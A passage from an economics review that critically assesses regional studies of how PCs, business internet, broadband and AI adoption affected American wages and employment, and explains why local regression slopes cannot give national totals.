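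The check on earlier trends is more persuasive. Between 1940–1950 and 1980, the pay gap did not grow faster in the areas that were better educated in 1980 (coefficient −0.036, standard error 0.058). So whatever favoured graduates in these areas seems to have begun after 1980. The spread of PCs fits that timing, but so would any other change that began then and favoured educated cities.

One such change is easier trade between cities, which could also have made graduates' relative pay more alike across the country. If it did, industries that employ many graduates should have moved towards cities where graduates' relative pay was low. Beaudry and colleagues found almost no sign of this, as changes in industry mix absorbed only about 2 per cent of the initial differences in education. They also note that graduates' relative pay became slightly more varied across cities between 1980 and 2000,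 when easier trade should have made it more similar. This second argument is weak, because their own model also predicts that relative pay becomes more similar among cities that adopt PCs.

The study shows more about the pay gap between graduates and others than about whether either group was better off, because a gap can widen when graduates earn more or when everyone else earns less. With controls, average pay in educated areas grew more slowly than elsewhere in the 1980s and faster in the 1990s, by similar amounts. Without controls, it grew faster in both decades.

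### Business use of the internet

Few businesses used the internet at the start of 1995, but by 2000 many had invested heavily in it. In *The Internet and Local Wages*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012) asked whether this investment helped poorer counties catch up, as optimists about "the death of distance" expected. The details here come from the 2010 revision of their 2009 working paper of the same title.

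The study did not count email and web browsing, which almost every firm had by 2000. A workplace counted as using "advanced" internet only if it had committed to at least two internet-based systems from a list that included purchasing, customer service and technical support. Such systems often changed how a firm dealt with its suppliers and required skilled staff. The data cover nearly 87,000 private workplaces with more than 100 employees, in 2,743 counties.

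Across all these counties, advanced internet use had only a tiny link with wage growth. Over five years, wages grew by about a quarter of a percentage point more in a county with the average rate of advanced use, 8.9 per cent, than in a county with none. Average weekly wages rose by about 20 per cent over the same period. PCs per employee and basic internet use had no clear relationship with wage growth.

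The economists then separated out 163 counties that had more than 150,000 people in 1990 and were in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in IT-intensive industries. They estimated a regression of this kind:

$$\ln w_{2000} - \ln w_{1995} = \beta\, N + \varphi\,(N \times \text{Top}) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon$$

Here $w$ is the county's average weekly wage, $N$ is its rate of advanced internet use, and $\text{Top}$ equals 1 for the 163 top counties and 0 for the rest. The coefficient $\varphi$ measures how much stronger the link between advanced internet use and wages was in the top counties.

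| | 163 top counties | Other counties |
|---|---|---|
| Wage growth, 1995–2000 | 28.6 points | 20.5 points |
| Part associated with advanced internet | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |

Wages grew 8.1 percentage points more in the top 163 counties, and advanced internet use accounts for about 6.3 points of that difference. A column about the research in Communications of the ACM adds that employment growth was also linked to business internet use only in these counties.

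Forman and colleagues call the result a puzzle because the internet was widespread but its economic payoffs were limited to some places. To benefit, a county seems to have needed high levels of education and income, a large population and IT-intensive industry all together. If advanced internet simply made skilled workers more valuable, every well-educated county that adopted it should have gained something. The working paper suggests that some places may have gained because large cities have more specialists to hire, and because firms with older computer systems could connect them to the internet cheaply and get more out of both. Elsewhere, firms may have found skilled workers without raising pay, or competition may have led them to pass the savings on to customers.

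The data cannot show which of these reasons is right, because they include only one average wage per county. That average would also rise if low-paid clerks lost their jobs, even if nobody got a raise.

It is also uncertain whether the internet caused the faster wage growth. Forman and colleagues used several instruments for internet use, based on local industry mix, the cost of telecommunications infrastructure and the programming skills available in related locations. They also found that the link in the top counties began in 1996, just after businesses started to invest. They argued that any hidden cause would have to operate in only these few counties, and they found it hard to think of one.

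The technology boom of the late 1990s is an obvious alternative explanation for the rise in pay in rich counties. It grew at about the same time as business use of the internet, and it was probably strongest in large, rich, educated places with many technology-intensive firms. An instrument based on industry mix does not separate the boom's effect from the internet's, because the industries most likely to adopt the internet were often the ones that were booming. The study controls for patents, professional workers and engineering students, among other things, which makes the boom a less complete explanation. Even so, the finding that poorer counties did not catch up is more secure than the estimate of how much the internet raised pay in rich ones.

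### Broadband and the number of local jobs

Most studies of broadband measure whether people in an area could get a fast connection, not how firms used it. In *Broadband and Local Growth*, Kolko (2010) compared about 26,700 areas, each roughly the size of a postal code, between 1999 and 2006. He related employment growth to growth in the number of broadband providers, measured in logarithms because the first few providers extend coverage more than later ones do.

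Employment grew about 6 percentage points more over the seven years in areas that went from no internet provider to between one and three (coefficient 0.064, standard error 0.012). This association was stronger in thinly populated areas and in industries that rely on IT. The same increase in providers was associated with about 16 points more employment growth in professional and technical services, but only 7 points more in retail.

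However, providers choose where to build, and they prefer places with many potential customers. If they expect a suburb to grow, they may build there just before the new jobs arrive. Kolko found that areas where broadband expanded before 1999 did not have faster job growth afterwards, which is some evidence that providers were not anticipating growth. Controlling for county population growth reduced the coefficient only to 0.050. Neither check rules out that providers responded to growth as it happened.

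Kolko therefore used the steepness of the land as an instrument, since laying cables costs more on steep ground. The results depend heavily on how much weight each area gets:

| Areas included | Weighted by employment | All areas weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.636 (0.238) | 0.009 (0.045) |
| Those with 200 to 7,000 jobs | 0.325 (0.065) | 0.127 (0.049) |

Standard errors are in brackets. The top-left estimate is ten times the ordinary one, and Kolko calls it implausibly high. The estimate beside it is close to zero. Steep land was only a weak predictor of broadband growth in the weighted sample, and it may affect employment in other ways, such as through transport costs. The abstract of the published article, *Broadband and local growth* (2012), says the instrument "leans in the direction of a causal relationship, though not definitively". That somewhat overstates the evidence,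 given how far apart the four estimates are.

Estimates from earlier broadband studies vary as widely. In *The Impact of the Broadband Internet on Employment*, Katz (2018) reports that a study of American states found 0.2 to 0.3 per cent more employment a year for each extra percentage point of broadband use. He attributes part of this to existing employment and migration trends. For Kentucky counties he gives a range of 0.14 to 5.32 per cent, which his table shows is the 95 per cent confidence interval for total employment. The range therefore reflects the imprecision of the estimate, not differences between industries as he suggests, and the true effect could be very small.

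### Did residents benefit?

An area can gain jobs without its residents becoming more likely to work. If broadband brings a town 10 per cent more jobs and its working-age population also grows by 10 per cent, the employment rate stays the same.

Kolko also compared counties, which are closer to the size of a labour market. In counties where broadband expanded more between 1999 and 2006, employment and population both grew faster. The employment rate and average pay did not change detectably, and median household income grew more slowly. People were no more likely to work from home. He concludes that the benefits to residents were limited.

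Kolko's county estimates are not very consistent with each other. The coefficient is 0.042 for the number of residents with jobs and 0.025 for the working-age population. The employment rate is the first divided by the second, so these figures suggest that it rose, with a coefficient of about 0.017. His direct estimate is −0.012. The two estimates can differ because each regression controls for the earlier trend in its own outcome, but the sign of the result should not depend on this choice. It would be safer to say that the effect on the employment rate is unknown than that there was none.

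The results for 1992–1999 are more favourable, with the employment rate, average pay and household income all rising more where broadband arrived. Kolko suggests this is because workers with computer skills were scarce at first and early adopters had to develop their own software, while later firms could buy it ready-made. The first providers may also have gone to the places with the best prospects, although Kolko controlled for each outcome's trend over roughly the previous decade.

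### How gains and job losses can coincide

These findings conflict less with the evidence on routine work than they seem to. Beaudry and colleagues study the relative pay of people who have jobs, so their data leave out a clerk who stops working. Autor and colleagues, who found that women's employment fell in routine-intensive areas, count that clerk as a fall in employment. Both can be right about office cities such as San Francisco, which had many clerks and many graduates, because PCs could eliminate clerical jobs there while making graduates more valuable.

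The studies also cover different technologies and periods. A system for ordering supplies online has different effects from a word processor that replaces typists, and a broadband connection serves households as well as firms. Forman and colleagues' data end in 2000, at the height of a boom, when people who lost a job could find another more easily than a few years later.

But part of the contrast probably comes from the method. Places that adopt technology early tend to do well anyway, which biases adoption studies towards finding gains. Studies that use the routine employment share avoid this particular bias. Among the adoption studies, the one by Beaudry and colleagues is the least affected, because it mainly compares areas with different levels of education in 1980, before firms had bought many PCs. So the evidence that computers raised graduates' relative pay in educated cities is stronger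 than the evidence that the internet or broadband created local jobs.

### Pay after housing costs

Higher pay in a city does not make workers better off if it goes to their landlords. Economists call pay in dollars nominal and pay adjusted for prices real. If housing takes a share $h$ of a worker's spending and other prices are the same everywhere, a city's advantage in real pay growth is roughly:

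$$\text{extra real pay growth} \approx \text{extra nominal pay growth} - h \times \text{extra rent growth}$$

Forman and colleagues associate 6.5 percentage points of nominal wage growth in the top counties with the internet. An extra 22 per cent rise in rents would cancel that gain for a worker who spends 30 per cent of income on housing. A cleaner in the same county whose pay had not risen would be about 6.5 per cent worse off. A homeowner would avoid the higher rents and own a more valuable house.

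Rents matter less for the pay gap between graduates and other workers. If living costs rise by the same proportion for both groups, the ratio of their real pay changes as much as the ratio of their nominal pay. But living costs may rise by different proportions if the two groups live in different kinds of housing. In the version of Beaudry and colleagues' model where people can move, graduates keep moving to a city with a large pay gap until the housing they want is expensive enough to offset their advantage. The pay gap in dollars can then be wider than the gap in living standards.

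Kolko also suggests that the benefits of broadband may have gone into higher land values. He did not test this because the housing bubble of those years raised prices much more in some places than in others, which would have hidden any effect of broadband.

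## Artificial intelligence and other recent digital technologies

Economists have also compared commuting zones to study artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital technologies that spread after 2000. In those years AI mostly meant machine learning, which firms used to recognise speech, sort images or predict what a customer would buy. Two studies find that employment fell in more exposed areas relative to less exposed ones. This loss is clearer than the one researchers found for earlier computers. A third study covers a wider range of digital technologies and finds a relative rise in employment in more exposed areas.

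### Growth in AI professions

No official figures show how much AI the firms in each commuting zone use. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, therefore counted the people with the skills to run it. From a national database of the software that employers ask for, they picked out 54 programs used for machine learning and data analysis. They kept occupations that required at least two of these programs and drew mainly on degrees in computing, mathematics or operations research. This left 19 professions, including data scientists, statisticians, programmers and web developers. An area's AI adoption is the growth in these professions over a decade, relative to all its jobs in 2000:

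$$\text{AI adoption}_c = \frac{L^{AI}_{c,\text{end}} - L^{AI}_{c,\text{start}}}{L_{c,2000}}$$

A small model explains why AI could either raise or lower employment. If $\kappa$ is the share of an industry's tasks that AI performs, spending on labour changes by:

$$d\ln(wL) = -\frac{d\kappa}{1-\kappa} + d\ln(py)$$

The first term is the work that AI takes over, and the second is the growth in the industry's revenue ($py$). If AI takes over 5 per cent of tasks in an industry that previously used no AI, and revenue grows by 3 per cent, spending on labour falls by about 2 per cent. The model also justifies the measure, because an industry with no AI can start using it only by hiring people to run it. This reasoning is less convincing for the data, since many firms already employed programmers and network administrators in 2000 for other reasons.

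Bonfiglioli and colleagues studied 722 zones over 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. Their shift-share instrument combines each zone's 1980 mix of 188 industries with the national growth of AI professions in each industry. They assume that the national shifts are unrelated to local shocks. The figures here come from the 2024 manuscript of their article, which was published in 2025.

With full controls, the change in the employment rate was about 1 percentage point lower per decade in a zone with AI adoption one standard deviation higher, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 1.5 points. The rate here is a share of the whole population, including children and retired people. The coefficient is −1.594 (standard error 0.377). In a zone with 100,000 people and 50,000 jobs, 500 extra AI professionals would therefore be associated with about 1,600 fewer people in work relative to other zones, a net loss of about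 three jobs for each AI professional added.

The estimated effect is negative in every version, but its size depends heavily on the method, including which differences between zones the regression controls for. The ordinary regression gives a coefficient of only −0.238. The economists attribute its smaller size to local booms, which lead firms to hire both AI specialists and other workers. With the instrument and no controls beyond region and decade, the coefficient is −0.671, and adding further controls more than doubles it.

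### Who lost jobs

Most AI professionals work in services, and growth in AI professions outside manufacturing accounted for nearly all of the effect. Services also accounted for about 60 per cent of the net job losses and manufacturing for 45 per cent, while farming and mining gained slightly. Bonfiglioli and colleagues suggest that the losses spread through links between industries, which is possible. But manufacturing employed only about a tenth of American workers and added few AI professionals, so its large share of the losses may mean that the estimate includes some other cause of factory decline. As with robots and Chinese imports, about three-quarters of the people no longer in work had left the labour force.

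The losses were concentrated among people without a degree, for whom the coefficient was −1.641, compared with 0.048 for graduates. Employment fell nearly as much in the lowest-paid fifth of occupations as in the next fifth, and much less in the middle. AI therefore did not produce the job polarisation that economists associate with earlier computers.

Employment of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) jobs rose, with a coefficient of 0.577, but much of this rise comes from counting the AI professionals themselves. In the example above, the 500 new AI professionals are 0.5 per cent of the population, and nearly all of them hold STEM jobs. The coefficient would therefore be close to 0.5 even if AI created no other STEM work. The gain in the best-paid tenth of occupations is about twice as large (1.040), so employment in some other well-paid jobs probably grew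 too.

### AI use or technology firms?

To separate AI from other technologies, the economists controlled for industrial robots, Chinese imports and the routine employment share. They then added shift-share measures of software, computers and communication equipment per worker, one at a time. The AI coefficient stayed between −1.57 and −1.74, and the coefficients on the added measures were close to zero. So the result does not simply reflect industries that bought more computers and software.

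It is less clear that the 19 professions measure AI. Yueling Huang, an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), points out that they are almost exactly the official group of computer and mathematical occupations, minus actuaries. They include computer support staff. Bonfiglioli and colleagues argue that ordinary ICT had little room left to spread after 2000, but Dillender and Forsythe report that adverts for secretaries listed nearly twice as many technologies in 2016 as in 2007.

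Many of these professionals also build technology for customers elsewhere. AI professions grew fastest in computer systems design, where they added jobs equal to an average of 2.4 per cent of the industry's employment in 2000 each decade, compared with 0.2 per cent in finance and insurance. If an insurer in Des Moines buys an AI system from a firm in San Francisco, the new AI jobs appear in San Francisco, while any clerks the system replaces are in Des Moines.

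When the economists excluded the 10% of industries where AI professions grew most, the coefficient was −1.945 (standard error 0.656), so technology firms alone probably do not explain the result. The remaining industries, however, could have hired computer staff for many purposes other than AI.

Another check used only data scientists, whose work is much closer to AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure again went with a 1-point lower employment rate, although data scientists made up just 0.01 per cent of American employment in 2020. The economists take this as support for their broader list, but such a small profession can hardly have displaced as many people as all 19 occupations on that list together. More likely, both measures identify places with a growing high-technology sector. Later AI adoption did not predict employment changes between 1980 and 2000 (coefficient 0.253,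 standard error 0.171), so whatever held back employment in these places seems to have begun after 2000, but it need not have been AI.

### Firms that report using AI

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, used a more direct measure. In 2021 the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey collected data from American firms on five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. For each industry, Huang calculated the share of firms using each technology and averaged the five shares. The highest average was about 6 per cent, in data processing and hosting.

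A zone's exposure is a shift-share measure that combines these national rates with the zone's 2010 industry mix and assumes that no firm used AI in 2010. It covers firms that buy AI as well as those that make it. Like other shift-share measures, it misses local differences within an industry.

The instrument uses each zone's industry mix in 1990, before the internet spread, and AI adoption in the same industries in the European Union. Acemoglu and Restrepo used European data on robots in a similar way. A worldwide change in an industry, such as the move from printed to online publishing, could still affect both AI adoption in Europe and American jobs.

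Between 2010 and 2021, the employment rate of working-age people fell by 1.25 percentage points more in the zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in the one at the 25th. The plausible range is about 0.25 to 2.25 points. When Huang built the instrument from 1995 industries, the estimate was a quarter smaller and its range just included zero.

Exposure did not predict employment changes between 1980 and 2010, but this test is weak. The coefficient is 2.2 with a standard error of 4.7, so the data are also compatible with an earlier decline almost as large as the main estimate of −7.5, though spread over 30 years.

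Annual wages grew about 3 per cent less in the zone at the 75th percentile than in the zone at the 25th. The evidence for this is weaker, because the plausible range just includes zero, and the estimate for hourly wages is smaller and not statistically significant. The wage table is also dated 2010–2018 in its headings but 2010–2021 in its notes. An earlier version, *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2024), had the same main employment estimates but no wage results.

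The employment effect looks too large for the difference in AI use behind it. A zone one standard deviation more exposed had, on average, about 1.3 more firms per thousand using each of the five technologies. That means at most 6.5 more firms per thousand used any AI, if no firm used more than one technology. But the estimate implies that about 1 in every 100 working-age residents was out of work as a result. The effect may be large partly because firms that use AI may be much larger than average, and their job cuts may have hurt local shops and suppliers. But the measure probably also reflects other changes in the industries that adopted AI. Huang controls for robots, imports, offshoring and routine work, but not for investment in other software.

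### Huang's estimate for the whole economy

The local estimates compare zones with one another, so Huang built a model of the national economy to estimate the total effect. In the model, each firm decides whether to pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, which then performs some tasks more cheaply than people can. Zones trade with one another, and higher national income raises demand for work that AI cannot do. Huang chose the model's parameters to match the local estimates for employment and annual wages.

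| One more adopting firm per thousand | Employment rate | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| In a more exposed zone, relative to others | −0.75 points | −1.8% |
| In the whole country, if AI cuts the cost of a task by 27% | +0.14 points | +1.0% |
| In the whole country, across cost savings below 30% | −0.20 to +0.15 points | −0.8% to +1.0% |

The national effect can be positive while the local one is negative because the gain in national income reaches every zone, so comparing zones does not capture it. Whether the national effect is positive depends on how much money AI saves. If the saving is small, firms still replace workers, but prices and incomes barely improve. The 27 per cent figure comes from experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images, rather than from the technologies in the survey.

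In the model, with the 27 per cent saving, one more adopting firm per thousand raises national output by 5.5 per cent and income from capital and profits by 30 per cent. Gains that large from so few firms are implausible, so the model's estimate of the national gain is not reliable. The model does still show that local losses and national gains can occur together.

### Matching patents to industries

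*The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies* (Prytkova and Petit, 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the text of patents to measure exposure to 40 technologies. These emerged between 2012 and 2021 and include cloud computing, mobile payments, 3D printing, electric vehicle management and machine learning.

A language model turns each patent title, which describes what the invention does, into a long list of numbers. It does the same for official descriptions of 324 industries and for the tasks of 1,110 occupations. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity between a patent $a$ and an industry $b$ is:

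$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose each text were represented by only two numbers, one for payments and one for machinery. A mobile payment patent at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of about 0.98 to a description of shops at (0.9, 0.44). Its similarity to a description of mining at (0.1, 0.99) would be about 0.68. Prytkova and Petit remove matches that look mistaken, give more weight to patents that other patents cite often, and add up the scores for each technology.

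Office clerks, sales staff, managers and computer specialists were the most exposed occupations. A high exposure score means that a technology is relevant to a job, not that anyone has adopted it or that it replaces workers. For example, a scheduling program would match a secretary's tasks equally well whether it helped the secretary work faster or made the job unnecessary.

The local estimates combine the average score in each of 20 broad sectors with each zone's 2010 industry mix. The average score was 3.7 in the information sector, 2.8 in manufacturing and 0.3 in farming. Across 741 zones, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the employment rate by 0.67 percentage points between 2012 and 2019 (standard error 0.11).

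Prytkova and Petit call 0.67 their most conservative estimate, but their table has lower ones. The effect is 0.54 without the most exposed tenth of zones, and −0.04 when every zone counts equally regardless of population. With equal weighting, the effect is positive only after they drop the least populated tenth of zones, so the result may not apply to thinly populated places.

The instrument uses scores based only on patents from outside the United States, which addresses the concern that American conditions shaped the patents. But the resulting measure of local exposure has a correlation of about 0.99 with the original, and the instrument does not address the more serious concern that cities with many information and professional firms recovered faster from the 2008 recession for other reasons. The main regression controls for state, population and education, but not for robots, imports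 or the depth of the recession. The standard errors allow for correlation among zones with similar industries, but average employment shares imply an effective number of only about 13 sectors.

### Why the results differ

| | Bonfiglioli and colleagues | Huang | Prytkova and Petit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Local growth in 19 computing and mathematical professions | Share of firms using AI in each industry, combined with local industry mix | Match between patents and industry descriptions, combined with local industry mix |
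| Period | 2000–2020 | 2010–2021 | 2012–2019 |
| Instrument | 1980 industries and national growth in AI professions | 1990 industries and AI adoption in the European Union | 2010 industries and patents from outside the US |
| Employment rate, for one standard deviation more exposure | −1.0 points per decade | −1.0 points over 11 years | +0.7 points over 7 years |

The opposite signs do not necessarily contradict each other, because AI is only a small part of what Prytkova and Petit measure. When they separated the technologies into nine families, the one that includes machine learning had no clear effect on total employment (−0.04, standard error 0.15). That estimate supports neither the large losses in the other two studies nor a gain from AI. The families also overlap so much across places that their effects can hardly be separated.

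Differences in controls probably explain some of the gap too. All three measures give high scores to cities with many information and professional firms, and those cities tended to do well for other reasons. The two AI studies control for more of what set those cities apart, including their routine work and their exposure to robots and imports.

The studies also disagree about which age groups lose employment. Bonfiglioli and colleagues find that people aged 25 to 44 account for 88 per cent of the employment loss. Prytkova and Petit also find losses in this group, but gains among younger and older people. Huang finds the clearest losses among people aged 16 to 25 and over 45.

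One likely reason is that only Huang measures each group's own employment rate. The others divide the number of workers in a group by the area's whole population. Suppose 260 of an area's 1,000 residents are aged 25 to 44 and 208 of them work. If the group shrinks to 250, 200 of them work and the total population stays the same, the group's employment rate is still 80 per cent, but its workers fall from 20.8 to 20 per cent of the population. An ageing area would therefore seem to have lost jobs for younger adults.

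The same problem affects the results by education, since a population with more graduates has fewer workers without degrees. Huang's figures don't have this problem, and they still show the largest loss among people with only a high school diploma and almost none among graduates. The finding on education is therefore more credible than any of the findings on age.

### Generative AI

The employment data in all three studies end in 2021 or earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and generative AI came into wide use. The results may not apply to generative AI, because it can do some of the writing, programming and analysis that earlier software mostly helped graduates to do.

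Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* uses the mix of occupations in counties and metropolitan areas to measure their exposure to generative AI, much as Autor and Dorn did with routine work. Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-advert website, scored 386 metropolitan areas using adverts from the year to May 2026. It rated how far generative AI could change the skills in each sector, then weighted the ratings by each area's mix of adverts. On average, about 44 per cent of the skills in a local advert were exposed. These measures show where effects might appear, but they do not measure job losses.

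Nemecek, writing for the innovation policy organisation SSTI, describes a study that used unemployment records to follow unemployment risk by occupation group and state from 2015 to 2024. Risk in the occupations most exposed to generative AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. In most states it then levelled off instead of rising faster. ChatGPT cannot have caused the initial rise, so comparing exposed places before and after its release could wrongly attribute to it a decline that had already begun. The levelling off does not rule out an effect, however, since risk might otherwise have fallen back.

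In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used national payroll records on millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The study compares occupations, so it does not show whether exposed cities lost jobs or whether these young people found other work there.

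Even if none of them did, a regional study could easily miss the effect. Suppose young people in exposed occupations would normally hold 3 per cent of the jobs in one city and 1 per cent in another. A 19 per cent shortfall in their employment would reduce total employment by 0.57 per cent in the first city and 0.19 per cent in the second. If 70 per cent of working-age people have jobs, the gap between the two cities' employment rates would be about 0.3 percentage points. The standard error on Huang's estimate for one standard deviation of exposure is about 0.4 points, so a study with similar precision could not distinguish that gap from zero. A study that compared the employment of young people alone would be more likely to detect the effect.

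## From differences between places to effects on the country

Most of the evidence on computers and employment comes from comparing places, which may suggest that ICT affects jobs mainly in particular regions and hardly at all in the country as a whole. That claim could mean three things, and the evidence for each is quite different. It could mean that researchers find displaced workers only when they compare regions, that jobs lost in exposed areas reappear elsewhere in the country, or that a national average hides large differences between places.

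### Do only regional studies find displacement?

*Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) reviews 127 studies that measured the effect of technology on employment in at least one developed country. They came from an academic database search that returned 8,748 results published between January 1988 and 21 April 2021. Of the 127 studies, 37 tested whether ICT replaces workers. Twenty-three found that it does, nine found no such effect, and five had weak or mixed results.

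| What the 23 supporting studies compared | Number |
|---|---|
| Industries | 10 |
| Firms or individual workers | 6 |
| Whole countries | 5 |
| Regions | 2 |

The figure for industries is what remains after subtracting the other groups. Researchers therefore find displacement in every kind of data, and regional studies contribute the fewest examples. The two regional examples, both American, are Autor and Dorn's study of service jobs and Autor and colleagues' 2015 article on trade and technology. They share two authors and a measure of routine work, so they are not really independent. Studies of Canadian regions and French cities found no replacement of workers. But the French study looked at dismissals, so it could miss an office that did not replace clerks who retired.

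The review shows less about total employment. Hötte and colleagues treat a rise in the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers as a sign of replacement, though they acknowledge it isn't proof. A firm with 50 clerks and 50 engineers that hires 50 more engineers doubles this ratio without losing any clerks. Among the 26 ICT studies with a result for total employment, seven found a gain and two found a loss. Six found little or no clear effect, and 11 found that the answer depended on something else, such as the type of worker.

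Hötte and colleagues conclude in their review that ICT does not appear to reduce employment overall. A count of seven studies against two is weak support for this, because it ignores the size and precision of each estimate. They also list Autor and colleagues' article as evidence that growth in abstract and manual work made up for the loss of routine jobs. But in that article's estimates, those gains replaced less than half of the loss for the population as a whole.

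Journals also publish clear results more readily than null results. Hötte and colleagues acknowledge this bias but see no reason why it should affect evidence of job losses and job creation differently. Their cut-off date leaves out the local studies of AI by Bonfiglioli and colleagues, Huang, and Prytkova and Petit.

### Why a local slope gives no national total

It is harder to test whether jobs lost in exposed areas reappear elsewhere, because a regression across areas estimates only differences between them. In its simplest form, the regression is:

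$$\text{change in employment rate} = a + b \times \text{exposure}$$

In this example, two areas have the same number of working-age people. Firms add 10 computers per 100 workers in area A and 30 in area B, the slope $b$ is −0.1, and nothing except computers affects employment. The table shows the change in each employment rate, in percentage points, for three values of the constant $a$.

| | $a = 0$ | $a = 2$ | $a = 4$ |
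|---|---|---|---|
| Area A (exposure 10) | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Area B (exposure 30) | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| B relative to A | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Whole country | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The slope is the same in every column, but national employment falls in the first, stays the same in the second and rises in the third.

A regression estimates the constant, but in real data the constant also includes everything else that changed across the country, such as a recession or the entry of more women into paid work. If the national employment rate rose by two points, computers might have caused the whole rise, or they might equally have lowered the rate by two points while other changes raised it by four.

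Economists call this the missing intercept problem. Moll, in *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides, sets it out by separating two effects:

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + \gamma X + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome in area $i$, $x_i$ is the area's own exposure and $X$ is the average exposure of all areas. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of an area's own exposure, and $\gamma$ is the effect of the country's average exposure on every area. The national effect is $(\beta + \gamma)X$. Because $X$ is the same for all areas, $\gamma X$ becomes part of the constant, and a regression across areas cannot estimate $\gamma$. In the example, $X$ is 20, $\beta$ is −0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

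Multiplying the slope by average exposure gives a national loss of two points in every column of the table, but that figure is correct only in the first column. Moll gives a real example from another 2013 study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who attributed a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment to Chinese imports. They multiplied a regional coefficient by the total growth in imports, which is valid only under strong assumptions.

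The same calculation gives an absurd answer for the routine employment share. Autor and colleagues' coefficient for the employment rate was −0.21, and the average area had a routine share of about 30 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a national fall in the employment rate of more than six percentage points a decade. This assumes that computers would have had no effect in an area without routine jobs, but no such area exists. Even at the 20th percentile, the routine share in 1980 was 29.4 per cent. The calculation therefore extrapolates far beyond the narrow range of exposure in the data.

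### What the constant contains

Suppose an insurer in Hartford replaces half of its claims clerks with software. Hartford loses the jobs, but the benefits spread more widely. If premiums fall, households all over the country have more to spend, and businesses that buy insurance have lower costs. The insurer's shareholders receive higher dividends wherever they live. The firm that wrote the software may hire programmers in Seattle. In a regression that compares areas, gains that reach all areas equally raise the constant and leave the slope unchanged.

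The constant can also include losses. Clerks who lose their jobs buy fewer cars and televisions, which reduces employment in factories far from Hartford. Economic theory alone does not show whether the gains or the losses are larger.

To estimate the constant, researchers need evidence from outside the regional comparison. For changes in household spending, Wolf (2021), in *The Missing Intercept*, identified conditions under which the economy responds to extra private spending exactly as it responds to extra government spending. Under those conditions, researchers can use existing national estimates of the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which output rises for each extra dollar the government spends. If the multiplier is about one, the wider effects of the spending roughly cancel out, and the constant is close to zero. Wolf applied this reasoning to the American tax rebates of 2008.

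The method is hard to apply to ICT. A tax rebate changes how much people spend, but software also changes how firms produce and which workers they need. Government spending is a poor stand-in for those changes. Moll guesses that the missing intercept problem has no general solution and that each application will need its own model.

### When areas affect one another unequally

So far we have assumed that the indirect effects are the same everywhere. If they are stronger in some areas than in others, the slope is also misleading.

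Suppose areas A and B each have 100,000 working-age people, and software causes B to lose 1,000 jobs. The first row of the next table shows what happens if A is unaffected. In the second row, half of the jobs lost in B move to A, perhaps because better communications let a bank relocate its billing department. In the third row, people in B have less money, so they buy less from firms in A.

| | Jobs in B | Jobs in A | Gap in employment rates | Jobs in the whole country |
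|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is unaffected | −1,000 | 0 | 1.0 points | −1,000 |
| Some jobs move to A | −1,000 | +500 | 1.5 points | −500 |
| B buys less from A | −1,000 | −300 | 0.7 points | −1,300 |

The gap between the areas is largest when the country as a whole loses the fewest jobs. A local study would count each job that moves from B to A twice, as a loss in B and a gain in A. It would also miss part of the total loss when B's losses spread to A.

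Migration can even reverse the gap, leaving the area that lost jobs with the higher employment rate. Suppose 70 per cent of people in both areas have jobs at first, and the 1,000 people who lose their jobs in B all move to A without finding work. B then has 69,000 workers among 99,000 people, an employment rate of 69.7 per cent, while A has 70,000 among 101,000, or 69.3 per cent.

Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects in Space*, tried to measure such effects for Chinese imports. They treat the change in each area as the sum of a direct effect and the indirect effects of all other areas:

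$$\hat{Y}_i = \beta_{ii}\,\hat{\eta}_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \beta_{ij}\,\hat{\eta}_j$$

In this equation, $\hat{\eta}_j$ is the change in demand for labour that the imports cause in area $j$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is how strongly that change affects area $i$. The indirect effects can be part of a common constant only if a shock in one area affects all other areas equally. That would require areas to be linked very evenly, as they would be if goods cost nothing to transport.

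With 722 commuting zones, the equation has more than 520,000 coefficients, too many to estimate from only 722 areas. The economists therefore used a model of trade between areas to reduce the unknowns to a few. Their results depend on that model being roughly right.

They found that employment grew more slowly in zones close to others that faced heavy import competition, so losses spread to neighbouring areas, as in the last row of the table. Adão and colleagues estimate that Chinese imports eliminated about 3 million American jobs between 1990 and 2007, roughly ten times the estimate from earlier models of trade between regions.

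Ugolini (2026) studied the same imports across 722 zones and reached a very different result. He estimated the cost of moving goods between zones by rail, road, water and air, and allowed for effects on both suppliers and competitors. When a factory closes, its suppliers lose orders, but its American competitors may gain customers. The effect on competitors was stronger, and allowing for both effects reduced the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs by about 60 per cent.

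The two results are not strictly comparable, because Ugolini covers only manufacturing jobs while the figure of 3 million covers all jobs. Still, they differ on whether links between areas make the losses larger or smaller, even for the shock that economists have studied most. Neither correction can simply be applied to computers, because imports take customers from American firms while software lowers those firms' costs, and the effects on other areas could be quite different.

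### A national estimate for industrial robots

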